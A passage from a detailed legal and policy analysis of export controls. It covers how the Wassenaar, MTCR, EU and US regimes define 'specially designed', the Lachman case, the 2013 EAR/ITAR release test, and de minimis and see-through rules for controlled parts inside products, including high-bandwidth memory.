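The Wassenaar lists use "specially designed" throughout but do not define it. A note in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) explains that defined terms appear in quotation marks, and the Arrangement's dual-use list (2021) prints "specially designed" without them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Definition* (2012), a proposed American rule, confirms that the MTCR was then the only one of the four regimes to define the term. The December 2025 changes to the Wassenaar lists concerned particular goods, so the term very probably remains undefined there.

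Each government must therefore decide what "specially designed" means on the Wassenaar lists, and its choice can tighten one entry while loosening another. For instance, an entry on composite materials exempts semi-finished items specially designed for purely civilian applications such as sporting goods, cars and medicine. A carbon-fibre tube developed for bicycle frames might also fit a drone. It would lose the exemption if "specially designed" means "has no other use", but would probably keep it if the phrase means "developed for that purpose".

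National lists inherit these differences. Canada's 2021 list, from Global Affairs Canada, uses "specially designed" in its munitions group and "especially designed or prepared" in its nuclear group. The EU's November 2025 list drew on the MTCR Annex of March 2024 and the Wassenaar lists of December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). It therefore combines entries from a regime that defines "specially designed" with entries from one that does not.

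### United States v. Lachman

A hot isostatic press squeezes a workpiece equally from all sides in a heated chamber. It can make carbon-carbon, a carbon-fibre composite, dense enough for rocket components, including those of nuclear-capable ballistic missiles. In 1988 the American dual-use list covered presses with a chamber at least 5 inches across, along with their "specially designed" components, accessories and controls. *United States v. Lachman* (2004), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, concerns a control panel for such a press. The court took the facts in the light most favourable to the prosecution, and the defendants disputed several of them.

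In 1985 the defendants, who included Walter Lachman, the company Fiber Materials and its president, Maurice Subilia, contracted to supply the Indian government with an 18-inch press and a control panel. In January 1987 the parties changed the order to a 4.9-inch press, which needed no individual licence. On the same day, Subilia signed a letter stating that the panel and other subsystems would have spare capacity for a larger vessel later.

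The defendants shipped the small press and its panel in April 1988 without a licence. The recipient was a defence research laboratory, according to Energy Daily. Three years later the defendants' engineers connected the panel to a press above the 5-inch limit. They had bought the larger press from a Swiss manufacturer, so it did not need an American licence either.

The panel's design was strong evidence of what it was for. Subilia had told his engineers to base it on a panel for 20-inch presses. Subilia's panel could control five heating zones, although the press in the shipment had only two, and it had a switch for turning off the other three.

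At trial, the government argued that "specially designed" covered any control designed to be able to run a listed press, whatever else it could run. The defendants argued that it covered only controls designed exclusively for such a press. The judge told the jury that a special purpose need not be exclusive, and the jury convicted in March 1995.

The defendants then produced minutes of a 1975 meeting of COCOM, the Cold War body that coordinated Western export controls and whose list was the source of the American entry. The minutes show that the American delegation had defined "specially designed" equipment as equipment used solely for a particular purpose. The trial judge acquitted the defendants in 2003, finding that the Commerce Department had used several competing meanings and that the term was too vague to support a criminal conviction.

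The First Circuit reversed him in October 2004. It found that dictionaries supported both readings, so it turned to the statute's purpose, which was to protect national security without unduly restricting trade. A test of exclusive use would let exporters avoid the control by designing goods with both a permitted and a prohibited use. The court therefore held that a device is specially designed for a listed item if it is "intentionally created for use, and in fact capable of being used" with that item. A device that could work with a listed item only in theory is not covered.

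The court set aside the COCOM minutes because they were not public. It also set aside the MTCR's definition, partly because governments added it only in 1991, after the export, and partly because the Commerce Department had copied it into its rules with the label "MTCR context", whereas the entry for presses came from COCOM. The same phrase therefore had two meanings on the American list, depending on which regime an entry came from.

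The court gave "specially designed" a meaning close to the MTCR's "designed or modified". Under the MTCR's own definition of "specially designed", the panel would not have been controlled, because it could also run the 4.9-inch press. "Usable in" would have covered the panel, but also any general-purpose industrial controller suitable for a large press.

The result seems right on these facts, but the defence had not invented the narrow reading. *US v. Walter Lachman*, a 2008 filing from a later stage of the case, describes an affidavit in which a former Commerce Department specialist said he had given numerous exporters the "exclusively designed" meaning. The First Circuit answered that informal advice does not bind the government and that the company could have asked for a formal opinion. That is a fair answer to a company whose president had signed such a letter, though it would be harsher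 on an exporter who had simply believed an official at a seminar.

The court reinstated the convictions and asked the trial judge to rule on the defendants' request for a new trial. Energy Daily reports an eventual fine of $250,000 on Lachman, Subilia and Fiber Materials. The court's interpretation alarmed other exporters. According to the trade newsletter WTTL, an industry coalition backed the defendants' request for a rehearing and argued that the decision would significantly harm hundreds of American exporters.

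### The choice between a narrow and a wide phrase

The difficulty behind the case is a general one:

1. Some entries have to cover unnamed parts through a linking phrase.
2. If the phrase covers only parts with no other use, a supplier can escape it by giving a part a second use.
3. If the phrase covers every part that would work in the item, it also covers ordinary goods that nobody made for that purpose.
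4. Licensing ordinary goods burdens harmless trade and takes officials' time away from dangerous exports.
5. A narrow phrase therefore misses parts that matter, and a wide phrase covers parts that do not.

One could reject the first premise and name the parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security was considering this in 2012 but expected it to take many years, partly because the regimes would have to agree to each change in their lists.

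Defenders of a sole-use test can answer the second premise by requiring the other use to be practical. The Commerce Department had once defined a "specially fabricated" part as one whose use was limited to a particular machine "for all practical purposes". Under that test, a supplier could not free a missile's heat shield from control by selling it as a table top. This answer fails for the control panel in *Lachman*, because running a small press is a practical use. It works better for parts such as re-entry vehicle electronics, which are hard to adapt to a civilian job without wasting the features that make them expensive.

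The usual answer to the third premise is to add figures. The MTCR's entry for analogue-to-digital converters, which turn sensor signals into numbers, uses the phrase "usable in" but also requires features such as a military specification for rugged equipment, so it excludes most commercial converters. But a supplier can stay just below a figure, as the 4.9-inch press shows, and someone must revise the figures as civilian goods improve.

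These answers suggest that the dilemma is serious for any single phrase but less serious for a list that can use a different phrase for each item, as the MTCR Annex does. It remains serious for catch-all paragraphs, which cover parts of every kind and have no figures to narrow them.

A test of the designer's purpose, as in *Lachman*, avoids both problems in principle. A part stays controlled even if it has a second use, and ordinary goods stay uncontrolled because nobody made them for the controlled item. The drawback is that someone must prove what the designer intended. Subilia's letter made this easy, but an exporter who buys valves from a distributor may never see the drawings. Spare capacity is also weak evidence by itself, since engineers often leave room for expansion for innocent reasons.

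In its 2012 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security called for a test that exporters and juries could apply without having to "investigate and divine the intentions of the original designer". Exporters had also asked the bureau to make clear that "specially designed" meant more than "capable of use in". The bureau tried to meet both demands in the United States definition of 2013.

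## The United States test for a specially designed part

The United States has two main sets of export regulations. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use goods and less sensitive military items, while the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover defence articles. Since October 2013, both have used nearly the same two-step test to decide whether a part is "specially designed". The first step, the "catch", includes almost every part for a listed item. The second, the "release", excludes any part that meets one of a few exceptions.

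### Why the government replaced case-by-case readings

Until 2013 the EAR defined "specially designed" only for missile items. For everything else, exporters had to rely on the *Lachman* judgment or their own sense of the phrase. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013), which introduced the new test, describes several conflicting interpretations. Some firms applied the MTCR's sole-use definition to all their products, and others only to missile items. Some extended an official ruling on one product to whole product lines. Many treated a part as controlled if they had altered its shape at all for a listed item, while others thought an altered part was uncontrolled as long as some other uncontrolled part performed equally well. Two competitors could therefore sell much the same part under different rules.

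The problem became urgent when the Obama administration began moving less sensitive military goods from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Control List, starting with aircraft and gas turbine engines. The Munitions List covered most of their parts with broad phrases such as "specifically designed or modified". The new Commerce entries, known as the 600 series, needed a similarly broad phrase to avoid accidentally freeing many parts from control. In its 2012 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the reform might bring it 30,000 more licence applications a year.

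The 2012 proposal revised a July 2011 draft that had largely left out the designer's intent. Commenters pointed out that under the earlier draft, a part made for general sale could become controlled because its first buyer happened to put it in a listed product. The 2012 version made intent relevant again through two of its exceptions. It also kept nine objectives from the earlier draft, including that the definition should agree with those of the regimes and should not move goods to a higher level of control.

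The bureau received 31 comments. Most commenters thought the new version was a significant improvement, but they disagreed about what was still wrong with it. In its *Comments on Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2012), the American Association of Exporters and Importers asked for less weight on the designer's intent and more on the features that give an item its military function. In a letter published alongside those comments, the American Bar Association's international law section worried that, as it read the draft, a trivial change to a civilian part for a single listed product would make the part specially designed. Its examples included converting a part from imperial to metric sizes, moving a mounting bracket, and giving a rear-window defroster eleven wires instead of ten or twelve.

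ION Geophysical makes seismic equipment for the oil and gas industry. Its *ION Comments on "Specially Designed" Definition* called the definition overly complex. The company feared that purely commercial goods would face tighter controls so that military goods could move to the Commerce list. The bureau had also asked whether it could avoid the phrase "specially designed" by naming the controlled components. It received only four replies, and two stressed how hard this would be.

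The final rule kept the two steps and widened both. The draft's first step had caught a part only if a listed item needed it "to function as designed", and commenters asked whether that included anti-lock brakes or airbags on a military vehicle. The bureau dropped the requirement, so the first step now catches any part for use in or with a listed item, however insignificant. To compensate, the bureau added exceptions and relaxed others. It wanted a definition clear enough that ten people with the same facts would agree on whether the first step caught a part.

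### What the first step catches

The BIS glossary gives two ways for an item to count as specially designed. One applies to items of every kind. It covers an item whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for meeting or exceeding the performance level, characteristic or function described in the list entry.

The official example is a garage door opener. An entry on the Commerce list covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage door opener sends an encoded signal to operate another machine, so someone could use it to trigger a charge. It is not specially designed for that purpose, because its range is limited and its encoding is less advanced than such equipment usually requires. A device meets the test if its developers gave it a longer range, encoding that prevents interference and signals specific to blasting caps. The test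 is wider than the MTCR's sole-use definition, because other products may also have these properties, but it requires more than the possibility of use.

The other way applies only to parts, components, accessories, attachments and software. The first step catches any of these that is for use in or with an item on the Commerce list or the Munitions List, even if it has no special property. The bureau reasoned that a simple part may be essential for repairing a sophisticated machine. It also thought "peculiarly responsible" left too much room for subjective judgement to be the only test for parts.

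Only the "peculiarly responsible" test applies to complete machines and materials, and none of the releases do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014, last updated December 2016) explains that this one test serves as both steps for such items.

### Catch-all paragraphs and the entry for military aircraft

The definition matters only where a list entry uses the phrase "specially designed". One Commerce entry without the phrase covers valves that are at least 5 millimetres in nominal size, have a bellows seal, and are made entirely of, or lined with, aluminium, nickel or certain of their alloys. A valve with those features falls under the entry whatever its designer intended.

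Catch-all paragraphs depend entirely on the phrase "specially designed". The catch-all for military aircraft, 9A610.x, covers accessories and attachments as well as parts and components. In 600 series entries such as this one, paragraphs .a to .w name particular items, .x covers unnamed parts, and .y names minor parts that warrant only the lightest controls. An exporter with a bracket for a military transport aircraft first checks whether either control list names it. If neither does, the bracket falls under .x unless a release applies.

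Exporters sometimes also use "catch-all" for licence requirements that depend on an item's end use or end user. Those are separate controls, and the definition of "specially designed" does not affect them.

Where an entry uses "specially designed" to exempt goods, as the one for composite materials does, an exporter applies only the first step of the test, according to the bureau's guide. Because that step covers a broad range of goods, the exemption is also broad, which favours the exporter.

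### The six releases

Two groups of goods matter for the releases. Unlisted goods, which the regulations label EAR99, are subject to the EAR but do not fall under any list entry. Lightly controlled goods, such as ordinary civil aircraft, are listed only for anti-terrorism reasons. A part needs to meet only one of the six releases, and an exporter may check the releases first if one looks likely to apply.

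A part does not count as "specially designed" if the government has ruled that it belongs outside the control-list paragraphs that use that term. An exporter can request such a ruling for a part that seems too minor to control, but the Commerce, State and Defense departments must all agree.

**2. Named hardware.** This release covers fasteners (such as screws, bolts and rivets), washers, spacers, insulators, grommets, bushings, springs, wire and solder. A bolt qualifies whatever its shape or material, even if it was made for a fighter aircraft. Brackets are not on the list, so the bracket in the earlier example needs a different release, even though it may be no more important than the bolt.

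**3. A match with a part in a civil product.** A part is not specially designed if it has the same function and performance as a part used in an unlisted or lightly controlled product that is or was in production. Its form and fit must also be the same or "equivalent", meaning the maker changed the part's form only to make it fit.

The bureau's guide gives the example of two fuel pumps from a civil aircraft in production, both modified for a military aircraft. The maker of the first pump reshapes it to fit the space available and changes nothing else, so it is equivalent to the civil pump and is not specially designed. The maker of the second also uses stronger materials so that it can pump at a higher pressure. The second pump is not equivalent, because its performance has changed as well as its fit.

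The word "equivalent" partly resolves the bar association's complaint about trivial changes. A moved mounting bracket should now pass. An eleventh defroster wire probably passes only if the maker added it to suit a different window.

Lightly controlled products need an extra rule because some of their own entries cover specially designed parts. The official example is a gasket for a tractor listed in such an entry. The gasket is released if it is also used in unlisted pick-up trucks or lightly controlled civil aircraft that are in production. This release isn't available if the gasket is used only in the tractors. Without the extra rule, a gasket could be released merely because it was used in a tractor, and the control on tractor parts would cover almost nothing.

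The test also has to distinguish production from development. A product remains in production if its maker improves only its reliability, cost or features. A new version that changes the basic performance counts as being in development until it enters production itself. The American Association of Exporters and Importers objected that quality improvements can also change basic performance, a fair point about products that improve gradually.

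**4. Development for mixed use.** A part is exempt if its developer knew it would be used in both listed products and unlisted or lightly controlled ones. The 2012 proposal's example is an actuator developed for both military aircraft and civil transport aircraft. The control panel in *Lachman*, which could run both a small unlisted press and a large listed one, might qualify today.

**5. General-purpose development.** This release covers parts developed without knowledge of use in a particular product, such as the F/A-18 fighter, or a type of product, such as aircraft. Many electronic components sold from catalogues are developed this way. The bureau's guide also applies the release to a part developed for machine tools, medical equipment and aircraft, which is hard to reconcile with the wording. Such a part would often qualify for the mixed-use release anyway.

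**6. Development for lightly controlled or unlisted goods.** This release covers a part whose developer knew it was for both lightly controlled and unlisted products, or for unlisted products alone. The bureau added it in the final rule to simplify the mixed-use release. A part developed only for lightly controlled tractors does not qualify, for the same reason as the tractor gasket.

None of these releases applies to a part that a list names or describes by its features. In the bureau's view, the government has a duty to list any component important enough to control regardless of its civil uses.

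### Proof from the time of development

The fourth, fifth and sixth releases depend on what the developer knew, and an exporter can use them only with documents from the time of development that together prove it. The regulations give concept designs, marketing plans, declarations in patent applications and contracts as examples. The bureau refused to add military specifications to these examples because, it said, a specification is only one factor in deciding a part's status.

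Later sales do not change a part's status. If a firm can show that it developed a valve for both civil and military trucks, the valve stays outside the control even if armies buy nearly every unit. The bar association welcomed this rule because many manufacturers sell through distributors and never learn who uses their parts.

"Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the ITAR allow officials to infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of facts. A designer therefore can't make a part "general-purpose" by deliberately not asking what the customer is building.

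Old parts are a problem because their records may no longer exist. The bureau reasons that a part developed for civil products has probably been used in one, so the exporter can use the third release, which does not depend on the part's history. In its guide, the bureau gives the example of an exporter who did not make a twenty-year-old component and does not know its original purpose. The third release may apply if basic consumer goods now in production use the component.

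### How the test applies to software

The third release compares parts by form, fit, function and performance capability. These ideas come from engineering, so the regulations define each of them separately for software:

| Term | For a physical good | For software |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Its configuration, material and material properties | Its design, logic flow and algorithms |
| Fit | Its ability to connect with or become part of another item | Its ability to interface or connect with an item subject to the EAR |
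| Function | The action it is designed to perform | The action it performs on such an item or as a stand-alone application |
| Performance capability | How effectively it performs a designated function in a given environment, for example in speed, pressure or accuracy | How effectively it performs a designated function |

Suppose a firm sells a program that balances fuel between the tanks of a civil airliner, and then adapts it for a military transport aircraft. If the firm changes only the code that connects the program to the aircraft's sensors, it has altered the form solely for fit, and the program should be released from control. If it also rewrites the algorithm to respond faster, the performance changes and the release no longer applies. On a strict reading, even a new algorithm that performs exactly as well as the old one would disqualify the program, since algorithms are part of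 its form.

The EAR define "equivalent" only for commodities, which they treat as a separate class of item from software, but the bureau's guide applies the same meaning to software.

Performance is harder to compare for software than for a pump. The definition for physical goods gives examples of what to measure, but the one for software gives none. The software definition is also written for a program with a designated function, such as balancing fuel. An exporter of a program with many uses would have to decide which functions to compare, and that choice could determine the result.

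The second release does not cover software, so a program is not released merely because it is simple and common. The definition mostly does not apply to know-how, because the control lists usually use the term "required" for it instead.

### The State Department's version and the current text

The eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed*, the ITAR definition in force on 10 August 2026, has the same catch and five of the six releases. It lacks the sixth because the Munitions List has no lightly controlled tier. The August 2026 regulations of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keep the glossary's wording on equivalence, software, the gasket and development records.

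The same words can produce different answers under the two sets of regulations. The ITAR version of the third release depends only on whether the other product is off the Munitions List. Suppose two military aircraft share an unnamed hydraulic fitting, and one aircraft is on the Munitions List while the other is in production and on the Commerce list. The second aircraft releases the fitting from the ITAR. The exporter must then apply the EAR definition, under which 9A610.x controls the fitting because both aircraft are military. An exporter may have to apply the definition three times, once under the ITAR, once for the 600 series and once for the rest of the Commerce list.

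### Predictability, escape routes and complexity

The test has made the status of many parts easier to predict. Anyone can recognize a washer, and an engineer can compare a pump with its civil counterpart without asking what the designer intended. The test helps less with the three releases that depend on records. People with the same facts may well agree, but a distributor may not have the manufacturer's development file. The distributor could then have to treat a part as controlled while the manufacturer exports an identical one freely.

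The bureau acknowledged that its demand for documents was stricter than many exporters had expected, and that the definition might increase the number of controlled items. Such an increase is hard to reconcile with the objective of not raising the level of control. The bureau argued that any increase would mainly affect firms that had previously misread "specially designed".

The third release is the easiest way for a part originally designed for military use to leave export control. In an example from the 2012 proposal, a manufacturer uses a radiator in a civilian fire truck. The radiator was designed in the 1980s for large military transport vehicles and has since become much cheaper. Once the truck enters production, the radiator no longer counts as specially designed, although it still works just as well in a military vehicle.

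The bureau reasons that such a part has crossed over into wider commercial use. This argument is persuasive when the civil product sells widely, because a foreign buyer can get the part as a spare, and controlling it mostly costs American firms sales. The argument is less persuasive when the product sells in small numbers. The definition sets no minimum number of units, and a discontinued product still counts. In principle, a manufacturer could free a military part from control by putting it into a minor civil product. The government could respond by naming the part on a control list, but that takes a rule change, and the manufacturer could export the part in the meantime.

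Critics of the test's complexity have a good case. The bureau's guide uses 30 questions and answers to explain a definition that was meant to be simple. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarification to Scope of Certain "600 series" Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs)* (2014) further explains how the phrase applies to printed circuit boards, circuit card assemblies and multichip modules. Large firms can employ specialists to apply the test, but a small manufacturer may find it easier to ask the government for a ruling, which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

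ION Geophysical went further and argued that the old approach had worked, since only one case about the meaning of the phrase had gone to trial in 24 years. This is weak evidence, because exporters can follow incompatible readings for decades without prosecution, and the bureau found that they had. The company's stronger argument was that, contrary to the bureau's 2012 claim, no definition could be consistent with both *Lachman* and the MTCR, because the two conflict. The final definition matches neither. It covers many parts that have other uses, which the MTCR's definition would leave out, and its mixed-use release may free parts that *Lachman* would control.

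## Controlled parts inside uncontrolled goods

A supplier can also send a controlled part abroad inside a product that no control list mentions. If licensing officers looked only at the product, a buyer could order it and take out the part. But if every product were controlled as strictly as its most sensitive part, an airliner could need a weapons licence because of one chip. Governments have written several rules between these extremes. Depending on the rule, an officer considers whether the buyer can extract the part, how important it is to the product, or its share of the product's price.

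### Category I items that a buyer can remove or copy

Under the MTCR, a system that contains a Category I item is itself in Category I, however small or cheap the item is, unless the item "cannot be separated, removed or duplicated". This exception is narrow because removal and copying must both be impossible.

Suppose a maker casts a warhead's arming mechanism in resin, so that trying to remove it destroys it. The buyer can't reuse the mechanism but may still be able to study it and build another, in which case the product stays in Category I. Software is usually easy to copy, so a product that carries Category I software will rarely qualify for the exception.

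The Annex does not specify how much effort counts. With enough time and money, an engineer can take almost any assembly apart, so the Annex, read literally, would exempt hardly any product. In practice, an officer probably considers whether the particular buyer could extract or copy the item at a reasonable cost.

This rule covers only Category I items. When a Category II part is inside an unlisted product, governments rely mainly on their own law.

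### The principal element note

Under a general note in the EU's dual-use list, unlisted goods that contain listed components need a licence if those components are the goods' "principal element" and someone could feasibly remove them or use them for other purposes. To decide whether the components are the principal element, officials weigh their quantity, their value and the technological know-how involved. They may also consider special circumstances that suggest the components are what the buyer really wants.

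The British and Australian lists contain the same note. Britain's comes from an EU regulation that the country kept after Brexit, which is the basis for the dual-use list in the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025). The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group use nearly the same wording for their dual-use equipment. Wassenaar's dual-use list does not appear to contain the note, so governments that apply the note to Wassenaar items probably chose to do so themselves.

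If an unlisted $100,000 cleaning rig for a chemical plant contains ten listed valves worth $70,000 in total, attached with ordinary flanges, the valves are very likely the principal element. A single $3,000 valve in the same rig very likely would not be. A $3,000 sensor that the buyer's country cannot make is harder to judge, because it accounts for little of the price but most of the know-how. The note gives the factors no weights, so two national authorities could reasonably reach different answers.

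That vagueness also has an advantage, because a supplier can't be sure of staying just below a limit that depends on judgement.

### Defence articles under the ITAR

The ITAR are much stricter. A defence article on the Munitions List stays under the ITAR after a manufacturer builds it into a product that is not on the list, unless the regulations specifically provide otherwise. Lawyers call this the "see-through rule", because officials look through the product to the part.

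The control applies regardless of the part's value or how hard it is to remove. If a European firm puts a $500 American defence sensor into a $50 million aircraft, it needs American approval to export the aircraft, and so does a customer who later resells it abroad. Some foreign manufacturers therefore avoid American defence parts and advertise their products as "ITAR-free".

Because of the rule, the definition of "specially designed" can affect the sale of a whole aircraft as well as its parts. A hydraulic fitting that stays on the Munitions List can restrict every later sale of the aircraft that contains it, but the fitting adds no ITAR conditions if the definition releases it from the list.

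### De minimis rules in the United States and China

The EAR use a percentage for many foreign-made products:

share = value of controlled American content ÷ value of the foreign-made product

For most destinations, the product is outside the EAR on this ground if the share is 25% or less. For a few heavily restricted countries, such as Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10%. Only content that would need a licence for the destination counts, so the same product can have a share of 20% for one country and zero for another. These limits don't apply to products exported from the United States, which are subject to the EAR whatever they contain.

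A percentage is easier to apply than the principal element note, but it measures price rather than danger. A $30,000 part is 30% of the price of a $100,000 product. If the maker adds $25,000 of civil equipment, the part's share falls to 24% and the product moves below the limit, although a buyer could do just as much with the part.

The United States has removed the de minimis threshold for some of the goods it worries about most. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a December 2024 rule that does this for certain foreign chipmaking equipment bound for China, Macau, other countries under American arms embargoes, or certain blacklisted companies.

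The same rule expanded controls on foreign goods that depend on American technology, even if they contain no American part. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to treat even one integrated circuit in certain foreign chipmaking machines as a warning sign that the machine is covered (Federal Register, 2024). It reasons that American tools are common in the factories that make such circuits.

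A rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies, in force since 19 November 2026, has no de minimis level either. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls this a "see-through" provision, because a covered American chip stays controlled after a foreign firm builds it into its own equipment. In this area the EAR now work much like the ITAR.

China set a far lower threshold in October 2025. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) requires Chinese and foreign exporters to get Chinese approval for certain goods containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. It applies to goods made outside China if the rare earths are in permanent magnets or in sputtering targets, the blocks of material from which chipmakers deposit thin films.

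Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls* calls this a "0.1% de minimis Rule", and Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* explains that the percentage is of the item's value. The ordinary American limit is 250 times higher. A $400,000 product could contain up to $100,000 of controlled American content without exceeding the EAR limit, but it would have to contain less than $400 of rare earths to stay below China's.

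China suspended its rule from 7 November 2025 until 10 November 2026 (Jones Day, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls*, 2025). The day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*). The extension includes the controls on foreign exporters of Chinese-origin rare-earth materials (Global Trade Alert, *China*, 2025).

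The American–Chinese trade truce expires on the same day in January. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the two governments were still negotiating an extension in late November. China suspended the rule within a month, so there is little evidence of whether manufacturers could trace such small amounts through their supply chains.

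### One survey drone under all the rules

Suppose a German firm builds a $400,000 survey drone whose short range and small payload keep it off every control list. It contains:

- an American guidance set worth $32,000, which is in Category I and on the Munitions List, and which a technician can unbolt;
- an American laser scanner worth $60,000, which is on the Commerce list;
- electric motors worth $6,000, whose magnets contain Chinese rare earths worth $200.

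| Rule | Deciding fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MTCR rule on Category I items | The guidance set comes out | The drone is in Category I |
| Principal element note | The controlled components are 23% of the price | Probably no licence, unless the order looks suspicious |
| ITAR | The guidance set is on the Munitions List | The firm needs American approval to export the drone |
| EAR de minimis rule | The scanner is 15% of the price | Outside the EAR for Brazil, but subject to the EAR for Iran |
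| China's 0.1% rule, if in force | Rare earths are 0.05% of the drone's value but 3.3% of the motors' | The drone is below the threshold and the motors are above it |

The MTCR result assumes that officials regard the drone as a "system", a word the Annex does not define. The EAR result assumes that the scanner would need a licence for Brazil if shipped alone. If it would not, its share for Brazil is zero.

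The principal element result is the least certain because it can depend on the "special circumstances" of the purchase, even when the drones are identical. A surveying company that orders two drones with ground stations and training evidently wants drones. If a buyer orders 40 without ground stations and asks how long the guidance sets last in storage, the buyer evidently wants the guidance sets.

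Under China's rule, the result depends heavily on which item's value is used in the calculation. When the supplier ships the motors from another country to the German factory, their magnets put them far over the limit, but the same magnets account for a tiny share of the finished drone's price. According to Pillsbury, the percentage applies to a specific list of goods, so a finished drone might not be covered at any percentage.

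The firm has to satisfy every applicable rule, so whether it can make the sale depends on the strictest one. If it replaced the guidance set with a European unit below the Category I threshold, the MTCR and ITAR problems would disappear and the American scanner would become the main constraint.

### Exemptions for aircraft, satellites and medical equipment

Some controlled parts are so common in ordinary products that governments exempt them by name. The MTCR Annex lists small, efficient jet engines because they could power cruise missiles, but they also power training aircraft and business jets. A note therefore allows exporters to supply these engines as part of a crewed aircraft, or in quantities appropriate for replacement parts. The same allowance covers software for using the engines, and a similar one covers the rugged flight computers in Item 13.

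These notes rely on an aircraft being an expensive way to obtain a jet engine. They do not depend on whether the buyer can remove the engine, which is designed to be removable. If a twin-engine trainer costs $6 million and each engine costs $400,000, a buyer who wants 20 engines for missiles would have to spend $60 million on ten aircraft instead of $8 million on the engines alone, and would then have to explain why the aircraft had no engines.

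The allowance for spares is easier to abuse because the buyer pays only for the engines. An officer has to use the fleet's size and flying hours to estimate how many replacements are reasonable. A buyer who exaggerates those hours could build up a small stock over several years.

The engine note's allowance covers only engines in crewed aircraft, not those in drones, presumably because a drone is already close to being a cruise missile.

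A comparable note allows exporters to supply listed propellant control systems as part of a satellite. The note also covers replacement software but not replacement hardware, probably because operators can update a satellite in orbit but can rarely repair one.

Medical equipment has a broader exemption. Wassenaar members agreed that equipment specially designed for medical use is not controlled merely because it contains an item on the dual-use list. An eye-surgery machine may therefore contain a listed laser without needing a licence, but the same laser may need one when a hospital orders it as a spare. The exemption is narrow in a country that interprets "specially designed" to mean "has no other use".

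The American version does not apply if any incorporated item is controlled for nuclear, missile, or chemical and biological weapons reasons. This limit makes sense because a few such parts could matter a great deal to a weapons programme, and buying a medical machine might be a convenient way to get them.

### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed beside a processor so that data can move quickly between the two. Without it, AI processors would spend much of their time waiting for data. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, estimate that HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip. Two South Korean companies and one American company make almost all HBM.

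Manufacturers make the memory separately and join it to the processor later, which allows a government to control it as a part. The United States began doing so in December 2024, mainly to slow China's production of its own AI chips, which relied on imported memory. The new entry on the Commerce list covers memory above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, calculated as:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the package or stack ÷ its area

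A hypothetical stack that moves 800 gigabytes per second and covers 100 square millimetres has a bandwidth density of 8 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The bureau used density rather than bandwidth so that a chip designer could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. Two stacks with half the bandwidth and half the area each still have a density of 8. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the limit.

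The entry mainly covers memory shipped on its own. If a package combines memory with a processor and its dominant function is processing, it falls instead under the rules for processors, which depend on computing performance. The entry still covers memory fixed to a chip that serves only as the memory's control interface.

The bureau reasoned that controls on the larger product would be enough. This is true only if the larger product is itself controlled or the buyer can't recover the memory from it. Grunewald and Akula write that, in late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly exploited this gap by exporting Samsung memory in packages designed so that it could later be removed in China.

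SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, considers the breach contained because the companies' revenues have returned to normal. This evidence is indirect, since the trade could have moved to other firms. Grunewald and Akula believe the incentive to smuggle remains strong. They want the bureau to warn manufacturers about suspicious orders and to investigate whether suppliers knowingly violated the controls.

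They give no figure for the memory recovered in this way, but stockpiling was probably a bigger problem. They say Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly bought 7 million Samsung HBM chips in the month between the announcement of the controls and their start. The companies did not need to disguise these purchases because the controls did not yet apply.

Under an older rule like the MTCR's, the packages would have had the same status as the memory, because the buyer could remove the memory from them. But such a rule would also cover harmless electronics from which a skilled technician could recover the same memory.

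The principal element note seems a better fit. The memory was presumably the most valuable thing in the packages and could clearly be removed, so the packages would have needed a licence. A consumer device in which the memory was a minor component would not. The American "dominant function" test sounds similar, but it doesn't depend on value or ease of removal, the two facts that mattered here. Honest exporters probably get a quicker answer from it, though.

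The bureau used a different method for memory that companies send abroad for packaging. A licence exception allows American and allied companies to ship some of the less advanced memory stacks directly to packaging sites, even in China, under conditions that vary with the site's ownership. A site whose owner is not from the United States or another favoured country must return the finished packages to the exporter, who compares the number of memory units in them with the number sent.

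A discrepancy of more than 1% blocks further shipments until the exporter resolves it. If 10,000 units go out and the returned packages contain 9,880, the missing 120 are 1.2% of the total, so the exporter must investigate. If the exporter can't explain the loss, it must notify the bureau within 60 days of discovering the loss. This procedure tracks the part itself, so it doesn't depend on how anyone classifies the package. It works only where the goods come back or a trusted company controls the site.

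The memory control was still in place in November 2026. Morrison Foerster and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) both report that the new rule on data centres covers advanced processors but not the HBM entry. A temporary licence for some supply-chain shipments of the memory was set to run until 31 December 2026.

Chinese companies may also get advanced memory inside finished American processors. Grunewald and Akula report that the Trump administration decided to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an AI processor with considerably more memory bandwidth than its Chinese rivals. But memory sold separately to Chinese companies faces a presumption of denial. The two policies are compatible if the aim is to stop China from building its own AI chips, since memory attached to an H200 does little to help a Chinese chipmaker unless someone can remove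 and reuse it.

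## Kits, unassembled goods and unfinished parts

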